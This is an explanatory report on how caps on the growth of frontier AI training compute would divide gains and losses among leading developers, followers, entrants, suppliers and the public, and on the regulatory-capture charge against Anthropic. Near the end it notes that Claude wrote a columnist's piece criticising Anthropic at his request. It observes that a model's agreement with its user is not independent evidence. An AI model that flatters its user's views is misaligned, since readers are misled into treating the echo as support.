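# Who in the AI Industry Gains and Loses from Limits on Frontier Compute Growth

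## What a compute growth cap would limit, and whose interests it touches

A compute growth cap is a legal limit on how fast the computing power that goes into frontier AI models, the most capable of the day, may grow each year. It is one form of pacing, which means deliberately moderating how fast frontier AI capabilities advance. No country has such a cap in force. Pacing reached national politics in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). People have since argued about the companies' motives as much as about safety.

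### Compute, inference and why developers buy more of both

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to develop an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. Much the same chips can do both training and inference, so a developer barred from training models in a data center can often still use it to serve customers.

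Developers buy more compute for both purposes because each helps to pay for the other. Models trained with more compute, power and data have consistently performed better, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Better models attract customers, who need inference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $30 billion three months later. The electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centers grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to supply roughly two million American homes.

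By the latest measurement, from November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year. Older estimates were four to five times a year, as Kumar and Manning noted in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The latest figure is less reliable for the last eighteen months than for the whole period, because data after early 2025 are sparse for closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. Developers increased compute by running more chips at once, using better chips and training for longer. Longer training accounts for about a third of the growth, and Epoch AI expects that source to run out around 2027, since runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense.

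### What a growth cap is, and when it binds

A growth cap limits the factor by which frontier training compute may rise each year, while a fixed ceiling keeps the limit at a set number of operations, such as 10²⁷. A 2023 proposal would cap the growth of training runs worldwide at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.58. Training compute could therefore grow by 58% a year, doubling every 18 months. Over five years, this cap would allow a tenfold increase, compared with about 3,000-fold on the present trend.

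The proposer offered this as a shared target, like the 2°C climate goal, rather than as draft legislation. The limit in year Y was 10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) FLOP, or about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 2026. Grok 4 took about 80 times that. Even GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, exceeded the limit, which would not have risen to GPT-4's level until about 2029, so the target would have begun as a moratorium. Anyone drafting a growth cap today would have to pick a newer base, and the base can matter as much as the growth rate.

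Because chips get cheaper, spending can grow more slowly than compute. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. If compute may grow by 58% a year, a developer could use its whole allowance while raising real spending on its largest run by only about 6% a year. Training costs have recently risen 3.5-fold a year. A cap at the 2023 rate would therefore nearly freeze training budgets, so chip sellers and lenders also have an interest in where the cap is set.

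A cap is binding if it makes at least one firm use less compute than it otherwise would. A limit of 1.6 times a year would bind any developer on the present trend, while a limit of ten times a year would probably bind nobody. A cap can also stop binding without being amended. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as frontier training compute, so the leading developers cannot grow faster than the chip supply indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers together start with a fifth of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Within five years they use about 80% of it. The chip supply would then limit their growth, and a cap of, say, threefold a year might have no effect.

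Drafters would also have to choose between an own-base cap, which limits each firm's growth from its own past level, and a common ceiling, which sets one rising limit for all firms.

### Three things a cap could limit

The narrowest choice is to limit the largest single training run. This hurts the firm that is about to train the biggest model but leaves most of its compute unrestricted. In their forecast, Kumar and Manning assumed that training released models takes 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to inference, experiments and other uses. A developer at the limit could put more compute into experiments or let its models reason for longer when they answer, and the firms best at this would lose least. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that gains from longer reasoning would undermine rules tied to the scale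 of training.

A second possibility is a limit on a firm's total compute for training and research. This hurts firms that depend on research more than firms with unmet customer demand. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes something close to it, but would cap the share of a firm's compute that goes to such work, not its yearly growth. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research and development that makes models more capable, and 19% for serving customers. Under pacing, the research share falls to 19% and the customer share rises to 51%. The company can still earn money from the freed chips, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also points out. A developer with more demand than it can serve might hardly notice the loss for a while, though its future models could suffer. One with few customers would own or rent chips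 that it could not fully use.

It is less clear how much a research cap would slow anyone down. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that achieve the same ability with less compute. A mild cap might therefore do little to burden or slow developers. A research cap would also be awkward to enforce, because someone has to decide which work makes models more capable, and Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of such work.

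The broadest cap would limit the total stock of AI chips. It would hurt the companies that make, house, power and finance the chips, because switching chips from training to inference would not avoid it. It would also reach well beyond frontier AI unless the law named particular firms. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably serves smaller developers, open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are published, so that others can run and modify them) and the systems that choose what people see on social media, among other uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a cap on chips owned would fall first on the companies they rent from, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

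### No growth cap is in force

As of early December 2026, all of these remain proposals. The existing rules that look most similar don't cap compute growth. The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but doesn't limit how large a model they can train. US export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips, and set no limit on how much American developers can increase their compute each year.

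A cap is not close to being adopted either. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, arguing that America must stay ahead of China, as Hsiao reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026), and none of the frontier AI bills in Congress has become law. Amodei describes his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), as "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) responds that developers could game this measure. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) divides the proposals into input limits (such as a compute growth cap), safety gates that a developer must clear before going on,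 and speed limits on progress itself. He complains that nobody has yet worked out how any of these would operate, so opponents attack measures that supporters do not want, and supporters promise benefits that might never come.

### The groups with something at stake

Leading developers are firms whose most advanced models are at or near the frontier, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick) and Anthropic probably a million or more. Followers are existing developers with less compute than the leaders, such as xAI, which had 600,000 to 700,000 at that date. The ranking changes, however. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has since built up the largest known AI data center, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. It has agreed to rent part of that data center and an older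 one to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, so a limit on Anthropic could also reduce xAI's rental income.

Entrants are companies that want to train a frontier model but have not yet done so. A one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026, *Financing the AI Buildout*) and takes around two years to build, so most entrants would have to rent compute.

A cap would also affect the developers' suppliers. Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, sell the equipment, and IT equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a training campus. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave own chips and rent them out. Power companies sell the electricity. Investors and lenders provide the money, which increasingly comes from outside the technology companies. Van Nieuwerburgh lists banks, private credit funds, infrastructure funds and property trusts among those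 exposed.

The public has several interests that can conflict. People bear the risks of AI and use its services, some live next to data centers, and many own shares. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, describe a November in which a backlash against data centers helped decide the US midterm elections and a market crash wiped out about $3 trillion. A voter could welcome fewer data centers and still lose pension savings when the companies building them fall in value.

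Google and Microsoft each belong to several groups. Google trains frontier models, designs its own AI chips, and owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which has signed deals with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A cap on training would hold back both Google's models and its rivals', and might reduce orders from its cloud customers. Microsoft rents data centers to OpenAI and sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, sharing the revenue with OpenAI. A cap that moved chips from training to inference could hurt Microsoft less than a cap on the chips themselves. Microsoft also develops its own AI, on a scale that Epoch AI could not establish.

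### The two rival claims

There are two competing accounts of what the industry wants. Each combines a claim about how a cap would affect a firm with a claim about the firm's motives, and the claim about effects can be true even if the claim about motives is false.

According to the entrenchment claim, leading developers favor limits because limits keep rivals out. If everyone's growth slows, a firm that is ahead has a better chance of staying there, and a challenger can no longer catch up by outspending it. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company asking for a slowdown is currently winning the race, though he allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine. The 2023 proposal drew a similar objection, that any firm without a model of GPT-4's size would have had to accept second-class status until 2029. EconoTimes reports in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs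 AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has argued that a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundredth of what leading models take, would burden smaller developers and so favor richer ones. Sacks was criticizing a threshold, not a growth cap, but the worry is the same. Critics call the result regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has been accused of this for advocating regulation.

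The opposing claim is that the firms with the most sunk investment, meaning money already spent or committed that they cannot get back, have the strongest reasons to fight any binding cap, whatever their executives have said about pacing in general. Capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections of over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the companies' operating cash flow for the first time. The companies are financing a growing share of this spending with leases, joint ventures and debt. They owe rent and interest whether or not the law lets anyone train on the machines, and the machines go out of date in the meantime. A binding cap could therefore leave them with stranded capacity, meaning equipment or contracted supply that can no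 longer earn back its cost. If this claim is right, their support for pacing should weaken once a bill proposes a specific limit.

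## How the design of a cap divides gains and losses among developers

Critics of a slowdown expect it to strengthen the frontier labs while smaller firms are still catching up, as Allyn reported in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). This is true of some growth caps and false of others, depending largely on whose past compute the law uses as its base.

### One example under two caps

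An own-base cap measures each firm against itself:

C_i(t+1) ≤ g·C_i(t)

Here C_i(t) is the training compute that firm i uses in year t, and g is the factor by which the law lets it grow in a year. A common ceiling measures every firm against the same rising line:

C_i(t) ≤ C_max(0)·g^t

C_max(0) is the training compute of the largest firm in year 0, when the cap starts, and t counts the years since then.

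Suppose a leader uses ten times as much training compute as a follower, and the law sets g at 1.6. The follower has the money and chips to grow fourfold a year. An own-base cap stops it from doing so. Both firms grow 1.6-fold, provided the leader uses its full allowance, and the gap never closes. Under a common ceiling only the leader is at the limit. The follower gains on it by a factor of 4/1.6, or 2.5, each year, and catches up after

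ln(10)/ln(4/1.6) ≈ 2.5 years.

From then on the same ceiling limits both. The table takes the follower's starting compute as 1.

| Year | Leader, either cap | Follower, own-base cap | Follower, common ceiling | Leader and follower, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 and 1 |
| 1 | 16 | 1.6 | 4 | 40 and 4 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 2.6 | 16 | 160 and 16 |
| 3 | 41 | 4.1 | 41 | 640 and 64 |

With no cap, the gap also stays at ten to one if both firms grow fourfold a year. So an own-base cap makes the leader's advantage hard to lose but doesn't create it. If the leader runs short of money and grows only 1.3-fold a year, an unrestricted follower growing fourfold a year would catch up in about two years, while a follower limited to 1.6-fold growth would need about eleven.

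The 2.5-year catch-up time is sensitive to the starting gap and the growth rates. It equals ln(R)/ln(f/g), where R is the leader's starting multiple and f and g are the yearly growth factors of the follower and the leader. Real gaps can be much smaller than tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 2.6 times xAI's total compute at the end of 2025, and that gap would close in about a year at the example's growth rates. But fourfold yearly growth is demanding, since the follower ends up with 33 times its starting compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that OpenAI's compute stock was growing around 2.2 times a year. A follower can grow its training runs faster than its stock for a while by giving training a larger share of its chips. If its training compute grew only 2.2 times a year, closing the tenfold gap would take seven years.

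A tighter common ceiling helps the follower because it slows only the leader. The follower catches up in eight years when g is 3 and in less than two when g is 1.2. Under an own-base cap that binds both firms, changing g does not change the ratio between them.

A common ceiling can still protect the leader if it starts too low. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, the 2023 proposal for growth of 58% a year, sets one yearly maximum for every model in the world. It bases the ceiling on 2022, before GPT-4, arguing that a base set on the day of negotiation would reward anyone who stalled in the hope of a looser limit. In the example, a ceiling that starts at the follower's level would take 4.9 years to reach the level of the model the leader has already trained. If the leader may keep selling that model, no rival can lawfully match it in the meantime. One commenter on the proposal suggested starting the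 ceiling at the level of the largest existing models, which would avoid this problem.

Under an own-base cap, every firm would have a reason to train a very large model before the base year ended. A firm that later skipped one year's growth would have a limit 1.6 times lower in every following year, so firms might use up their allowances on runs they did not need. Drafters could avoid this by basing each year's limit on the firm's previous limit instead of the compute it used. They would also have to decide whether a company that buys a rival inherits the rival's compute history.

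### Entrants and exemptions for small developers

A strict own-base cap limits each firm to g times its own past compute, so a firm that was not training models when the law took effect can never start. Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that Google was the obvious candidate to monopolize AI in 2017. It had just invented the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, and had the money and computers to exploit it. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. Under a strict own-base cap imposed in 2017, Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, could never have trained a model.

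Barring entrants could also change the kind of research that gets done. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, reviews research showing that large firms spend more on research and development but tend to improve existing products, while smaller firms more often introduce disruptive innovations.

The obvious remedy is to exempt firms below some floor E:

C_i(t+1) ≤ max(E, g·C_i(t))

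An entrant can now go straight to the floor, E. After that it may grow only 1.6-fold a year, the same rate as the leader, so it stays at the same fraction of the leader's size. If a legislature set the floor at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the leader's largest run was the size of Grok 4's, the entrant would remain at a fiftieth of the leader's compute.

A fixed floor is harsher on late entrants. If E is 1% of the leader's compute in year 0, it is about 0.1% five years later. Developers also outgrow a fixed floor because the compute used to train notable models rises every year, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes. Raising E by the factor g each year would keep late entrants on the same terms as early ones, but would not let either catch up with the leader.

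Only a high floor does that. If E starts at the leader's own level and rises 1.6-fold a year, the formula becomes the common ceiling. A legislature could therefore choose a design between the two, for example by applying the own-base limit only to firms with more than half the leader's compute. A follower could then grow freely until it reached half the leader's size, after which the limit would apply.

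The exemption could depend on revenue instead of compute. a16z's *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds* argues that small teams also build expensive models, so thresholds on compute or training cost fail to separate small developers from large ones. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in such startups, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about costs is sound. A revenue test would let a well-funded startup train at the frontier before it had any customers. This would help new companies enter the market but weaken the cap, because a startup that has raised billions of dollars can train a model as dangerous as anyone's. Leading developers might also fund nominally separate startups to do their training.

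Limits on the share of compute that goes to research create a different difficulty for entrants. Larsen and Dean model a 15% cap on the share that a company may spend on making its models more capable. A leader with ten times a follower's total compute would also have ten times its research compute, though the ratio could change because either firm may buy more chips. If the cap applied to an entrant with no customers, the entrant would have to acquire nearly seven units of compute for every unit it wanted to use for research, and find some other use for the rest. AI Futures Project argues that a compute-based slowdown applies to all frontier companies equally, in the sense that a government could not use one to punish a company it disliked. The same percentage can still be much harder on a company with no users than on one with a billion.

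One of AI Futures Project's options would also help followers by requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute, 25% in the example, for safety research whose code and results they must publish, with limited exceptions. The firm with the most compute would publish the most research, which its rivals could read.

### Who collects the value of a scarce allowance

When a cap binds, permission to use one more unit of compute has a value on top of the cost of the computing itself, which economists call scarcity rent. An own-base cap allocates this rent according to past use, so it is a kind of grandfathering. In the first year of the example, the leader receives 16 of the 17.6 units of training compute that the law permits. If firms may not trade their allowances, the leader cannot sell this advantage, but it may be able to charge customers more for abilities that no rival is allowed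 to build.

Making allowances tradable turns a legal bar into a price. The most detailed scheme comes from Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, who would cap the power used for inference, not training, so their results carry over only in part. They treat each firm as choosing its compute, x, to balance a better model against cost. With trading, the best choice is

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

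where k measures how quickly errors fall as compute rises, a is the cost of a unit of compute, and b is the market price of an allowance to use it. The firm's free allocation, F, does not appear in the formula. It affects only how much the firm sells, F − x, or buys if that number is negative. In this model, then, the way a government hands out allowances decides who pays whom, and has no effect on how much compute each firm uses.

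That result depends on conditions that frontier AI doesn't meet. It requires a market in which no firm can move the price, but Goldstein and Salib count three or perhaps four companies at the frontier. The formula also leaves out rivalry, because it assumes each firm cares only about its own model. In the example, a follower that wants to grow fourfold in the first year needs 4 units and has an allowance of 1.6, so it must buy the other 2.4 from the leader. The leader can keep its tenfold lead by refusing to sell. It would presumably sell only at a price that made up for losing part of that lead, so trading might help followers much less than the formula implies.

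An auction gives the scarcity value to the public. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments cap the production of compute and robots, sell permits to the highest bidder and let the buyers trade them. The revenue goes to the population as a "Citizen's Dividend". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that this spreads the proceeds but leaves ownership of the machines concentrated. Similarly, an auction of training allowances would not necessarily help rivals catch up with the leader. Entrants would be much better off than if they were barred, because they could buy allowances at the same price as the leader, but the leader can usually afford to pay more. It might also buy allowances it did not need, just to keep them from rivals, unless the law limited how many one company could hold.

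In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, with a progressive tax below it. Because the tax rate rises with the amount of compute, the leader pays more per unit than its followers, which narrows the gap between them even before anyone reaches the cap. A tax can also raise money for the state.

Bornstein and Bedi would give out allowances for free, because they fear that companies would move abroad to avoid paying. They prefer benchmarking to grandfathering. Under benchmarking, a firm's allocation depends on its current output and on a standard of efficiency, so a growing firm receives more and an efficient firm has allowances left to sell. The regulator could also give less to firms that abuse a monopoly. Benchmarking suits inference better than training, because training has no obvious yearly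 output to measure.

They reject equal allowances because a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to turn customers away. If firms could trade, equal shares would mainly change who pays whom. Each firm in the example would receive 8.8 units. The follower could use only 4 in the first year and could sell the other 4.8 to the leader. Equal shares would also tempt people to set up companies just to collect them.

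### Gains and losses by type of developer

The signs in the table show how each developer's position relative to its rivals would differ from a world with no cap, where everyone's training compute grows fourfold a year. A plus means a stronger position, a minus means a weaker one, and ± means it could go either way. The common ceiling starts at the leader's level, and the last row assumes a cap that covers only American developers.

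| Developer | Own-base cap, no trading | Common ceiling | Free tradable allowances by past use | Auctioned tradable allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | + rivals cannot outgrow it | − loses its compute lead | + owns most of the allowances | ± pays for all its compute but can outbid rivals |
| Follower | − cannot use its faster growth | + catches up | − must buy growth from the leader | ± can grow if it can pay |
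| Entrant | − barred, or stuck near the exemption floor | + may grow up to the ceiling | − must buy every allowance from established firms | ± pays the same price as the leader |
| Open-weight developer | − as for a follower | + as for a follower | − has less revenue to buy with | − probably loses to bidders with more revenue |
| Foreign developer outside the cap | + keeps growing | + keeps growing | + keeps growing | + keeps growing |

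A leader marked with a plus might still not welcome the law. After three years of an own-base cap, it uses 41 units of training compute instead of 640. A leader with idle data centers could well prefer 640 units to a secure first place.

Open-weight developers benefit from a common ceiling for the same reason other followers do. When they catch up, the leader loses more than it would to a closed rival, because anyone can then run a comparable model without paying its developer. How much open-weight developers benefit also depends on how the law counts compute. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposes that all the compute that went into a model should also count toward any model built on it. A small company that adapted a large open-weight model could therefore reach the ceiling with very little training of its own.

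A foreign developer that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and can grow fourfold a year catches up in 2.5 years under any design that holds the leader to 1.6-fold annual growth. Unlike a domestic follower, it can then overtake the leader. An international cap would put it in the same position as domestic developers, as would a shortage of chips, which American export controls are meant to cause in China.

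### What the compute ratio leaves out

A model's abilities depend on more than compute, so the gap in abilities can narrow while the gap in compute stays the same. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given ability halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. If the follower learns of new methods as quickly as the leader, their compute ratio remains ten to one, but the follower keeps reaching abilities that the leader had earlier. With no cap and fourfold annual growth in compute, the follower in the example is about 11 months behind. Under an own-base cap that allows 1.6-fold growth, it is about 18 months behind. So even a cap that leaves the compute ratio unchanged gives the leader more time to sell abilities that nobody else can offer.

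Much depends on whether developers share their methods. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) warned that leading labs had begun to withhold information about their best models, and that abilities would spread more slowly if labs kept new methods secret. Followers could then need to discover more on their own. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examined 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that the compute needed to develop those that took significant resources doubles each year. The paper suggests that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, a follower limited to 1.6-fold growth in compute would gradually lose the ability to make the most compute-intensive discoveries itself.

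There is good evidence that followers can build strong models on small budgets. Goldstein and Salib compare GPT-4, which cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train, with DeepSeek's later and better V3, trained for just over $5 million. Critics object that the second figure leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had research costs too, and that others can now use DeepSeek's published methods. They put open-weight developers about six months behind the frontier. They also expect fast followers to keep up indefinitely, because each further gain in ability takes a much larger increase in compute. But their argument concerns a market without a cap, where followers may buy as much compute as they can afford.

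Diminishing returns do not guarantee that followers catch up. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) derives conditions under which they do. Catching up is more likely when a developer's weak areas have more room for improvement, when competition rewards improving them, and when the cost of further investment rises slowly. An own-base cap makes the third condition harder to meet, because a follower at its limit cannot buy more training compute at any price.

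Followers can also copy leading models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs. This takes far less compute than reaching the same ability independently. Anthropic says Chinese labs are close behind because of their talent, their use of loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation of American models. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it competes with those labs and wants the controls kept tight, but AI Futures Project agrees that distillation accounts for much of China's progress. If that is right, foreign developers would gain less from an American cap than the table implies, because they would have weaker models to copy. AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted altogether.

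Even when a cap leaves two firms with equal compute, the one with better researchers, data or access to customers is still ahead, and the cap doesn't stop it from hiring the other's staff. Researchers disagree about how much data from users favors the leader. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a flywheel in which use of a product yields data that improves the model and so attracts more use. Past a critical point the industry tips toward monopoly, and according to the paper, training on human feedback and AI-generated data is likely to push it in that direction. Goldstein and Salib think recent training methods have weakened this flywheel, because models now learn mainly by solving problems in virtual environments that engineers build. An entrant can build such environments without any users, though it needs money and skilled people.

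Customers may be harder to win than data. Corrigan argues that companies such as Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can decide which developers succeed because they control computing infrastructure and the channels through which AI products reach people. A follower that reached the common ceiling after 2.5 years could still be renting chips from one of these companies and depending on another to reach its users.

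## The argument that leading developers want limits to keep rivals out

A growth cap can protect the leading developers or erode their lead, depending on its design. Critics claim that companies such as Anthropic support limits because they expect the limits to protect them from rivals. Economists have long suspected companies in other industries of the same motive, and have explained how a company can profit from a rule that also restricts it.

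### Why a company might welcome regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. One of his examples was the American quota system for oil imports, which by his figures cost the public $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, though the oil industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He reasoned that refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner it attracted.

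George Stigler proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The federal Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Regulators also slowed the growth of young firms that did enter. A new savings and loan company could not attract depositors by paying more than the going local rate, much as a trailing developer under an own-base cap could not catch up by using more compute. Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but people have associated it with that idea ever since.

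*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a dominant firm can gain even from a rule that costs it money. A firm that cuts prices to drive out competitors loses money first and may never earn it back. If it can raise their costs instead, they sell less, and it can immediately raise its price or take a larger share of the market. A mandatory product standard, for example, might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

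The strategy pays if it raises the price at which the dominant firm can sell its current output by more than it raises that firm's average cost. In their model, this happens when

ΔMC_F / (1 + ε/((1 − σ)·ε_S)) > ΔAC_D

Here ΔMC_F is the rise in the smaller rivals' marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), ΔAC_D is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises, ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases, and ε_S measures how strongly rivals expand their output. If the leader has 60% of the market, with ε at 1 and ε_S at 2, a rule that adds a dollar to rivals' marginal cost raises the price by about 44 cents. The leader gains if the rule adds less than that to its own average cost.

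Neither theory explains why the public would accept such a rule. Yandle (1983) offered an answer in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. As a government economist in the 1970s, he had been surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he would succeed in abolishing costly rules. He compared them to the bootleggers who supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained a day without legal competition.

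Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) adds that bootleggers care about the details of a law. They want less competition but have nothing against drinking, so they would not support a ban on Sunday drinking. In the entrenchment claim, the researchers and employees who fear a catastrophe are the Baptists, and the leading developers are the bootleggers. The chief executive of an AI company could be both.

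### Critics who want fewer rules and critics who want other authors

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a strong model, he warned against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture" (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*). A month later he compared a regulator to the state offices that license American drivers, saying it would be "a DMV for AI" where models waited in long queues for approval.

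Most of Sacks's argument would apply no matter who wrote the rules. He thinks approval processes slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on, so proof that a particular rule helped small developers would probably not change his mind.

Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, argued in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that Anthropic can pay for independent testing and complex compliance work, while a ten-person startup can't. Rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size, he wrote, "are not public protections: They are barriers to entry". He likened them to approval rules for generic drugs designed by the makers of brand-name drugs.

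Miller was attacking proposals that Amodei had made in June. His article appeared in the same month as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from AI company employees that was much less specific. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort to develop pacing tools but proposed no cap, threshold or exemption, so any claim in July that it would or would not entrench the leading developers was a guess about how the limits would be designed.

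Amodei's September essay was more specific, and was criticized from both left and right. Sacks said that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and that Amodei had suggested as an inspector, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The conservative columnist Erick Erickson took up the charge in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). The column argues that audits are a fixed cost, which large companies can easily afford and startups cannot. It criticizes Amodei for leaving out legal liability, which grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic more. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's own model, Claude, had written nearly all of this at his request, but a model's agreement with its user is not independent evidence.

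Critics on the left object that the wrong people are writing the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf called Amodei's plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". He would rather have the Federal Trade Commission use its existing powers aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

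Karpf mainly criticized Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators desks inside the companies. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expected that evaluators without that backing would either be paid by the industry's investors or earn a fraction of what the engineers beside them earn and eventually apply for jobs at the same companies. He thought the arrangement would be more like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it audited.

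These critics use the same phrase but want opposite things. A strict cap that Congress wrote over the leading developers' objections would address much of the criticism from Noah and Karpf, but Sacks would presumably like it less than anything Anthropic has proposed.

### Do limits burden entrants more than leaders?

The accusation depends on four premises: that limits burden entrants more than leaders, that leaders gain more from this than they lose from being limited, that this gain explains their support for limits, and that they can shape the rule.

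The first is most plausible for testing and paperwork. An audit that costs $1 million would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million a year. It would take less than 0.002% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which had reached $65 billion by August, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples of the same effect in other industries. New drugs need proof of safety and effectiveness, which large companies can pay for more easily than small ones, and many smaller banks disappeared after the Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010.

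A limit on compute affects entrants differently from an audit requirement, and whether it keeps rivals out depends on its design. A single ceiling for all developers does not keep them out, because it barely constrains an entrant until the entrant reaches it. A cap on each developer's growth relative to its own existing compute does hold entrants back, unless they are exempt.

Amodei relies on this difference in his reply to critics. In an August 2026 post on X, which Kahn reported and quoted in *Fortune*, he said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. He wrote that its preferred form of pacing would slow only the most advanced models and leave followers free to close the gap. He said this would take business from the leading companies and benefit their challengers, including open-weight developers. This is close to a common ceiling, and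 he is right about that kind of cap, because the leader would lose its lead in compute. But this form of pacing is only a preference, and neither the employees' letter nor any bill commits anyone to it.

In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) also pointed to exemptions for smaller companies. SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols, spares companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption and had objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047, an earlier California bill. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them from higher compliance burdens.

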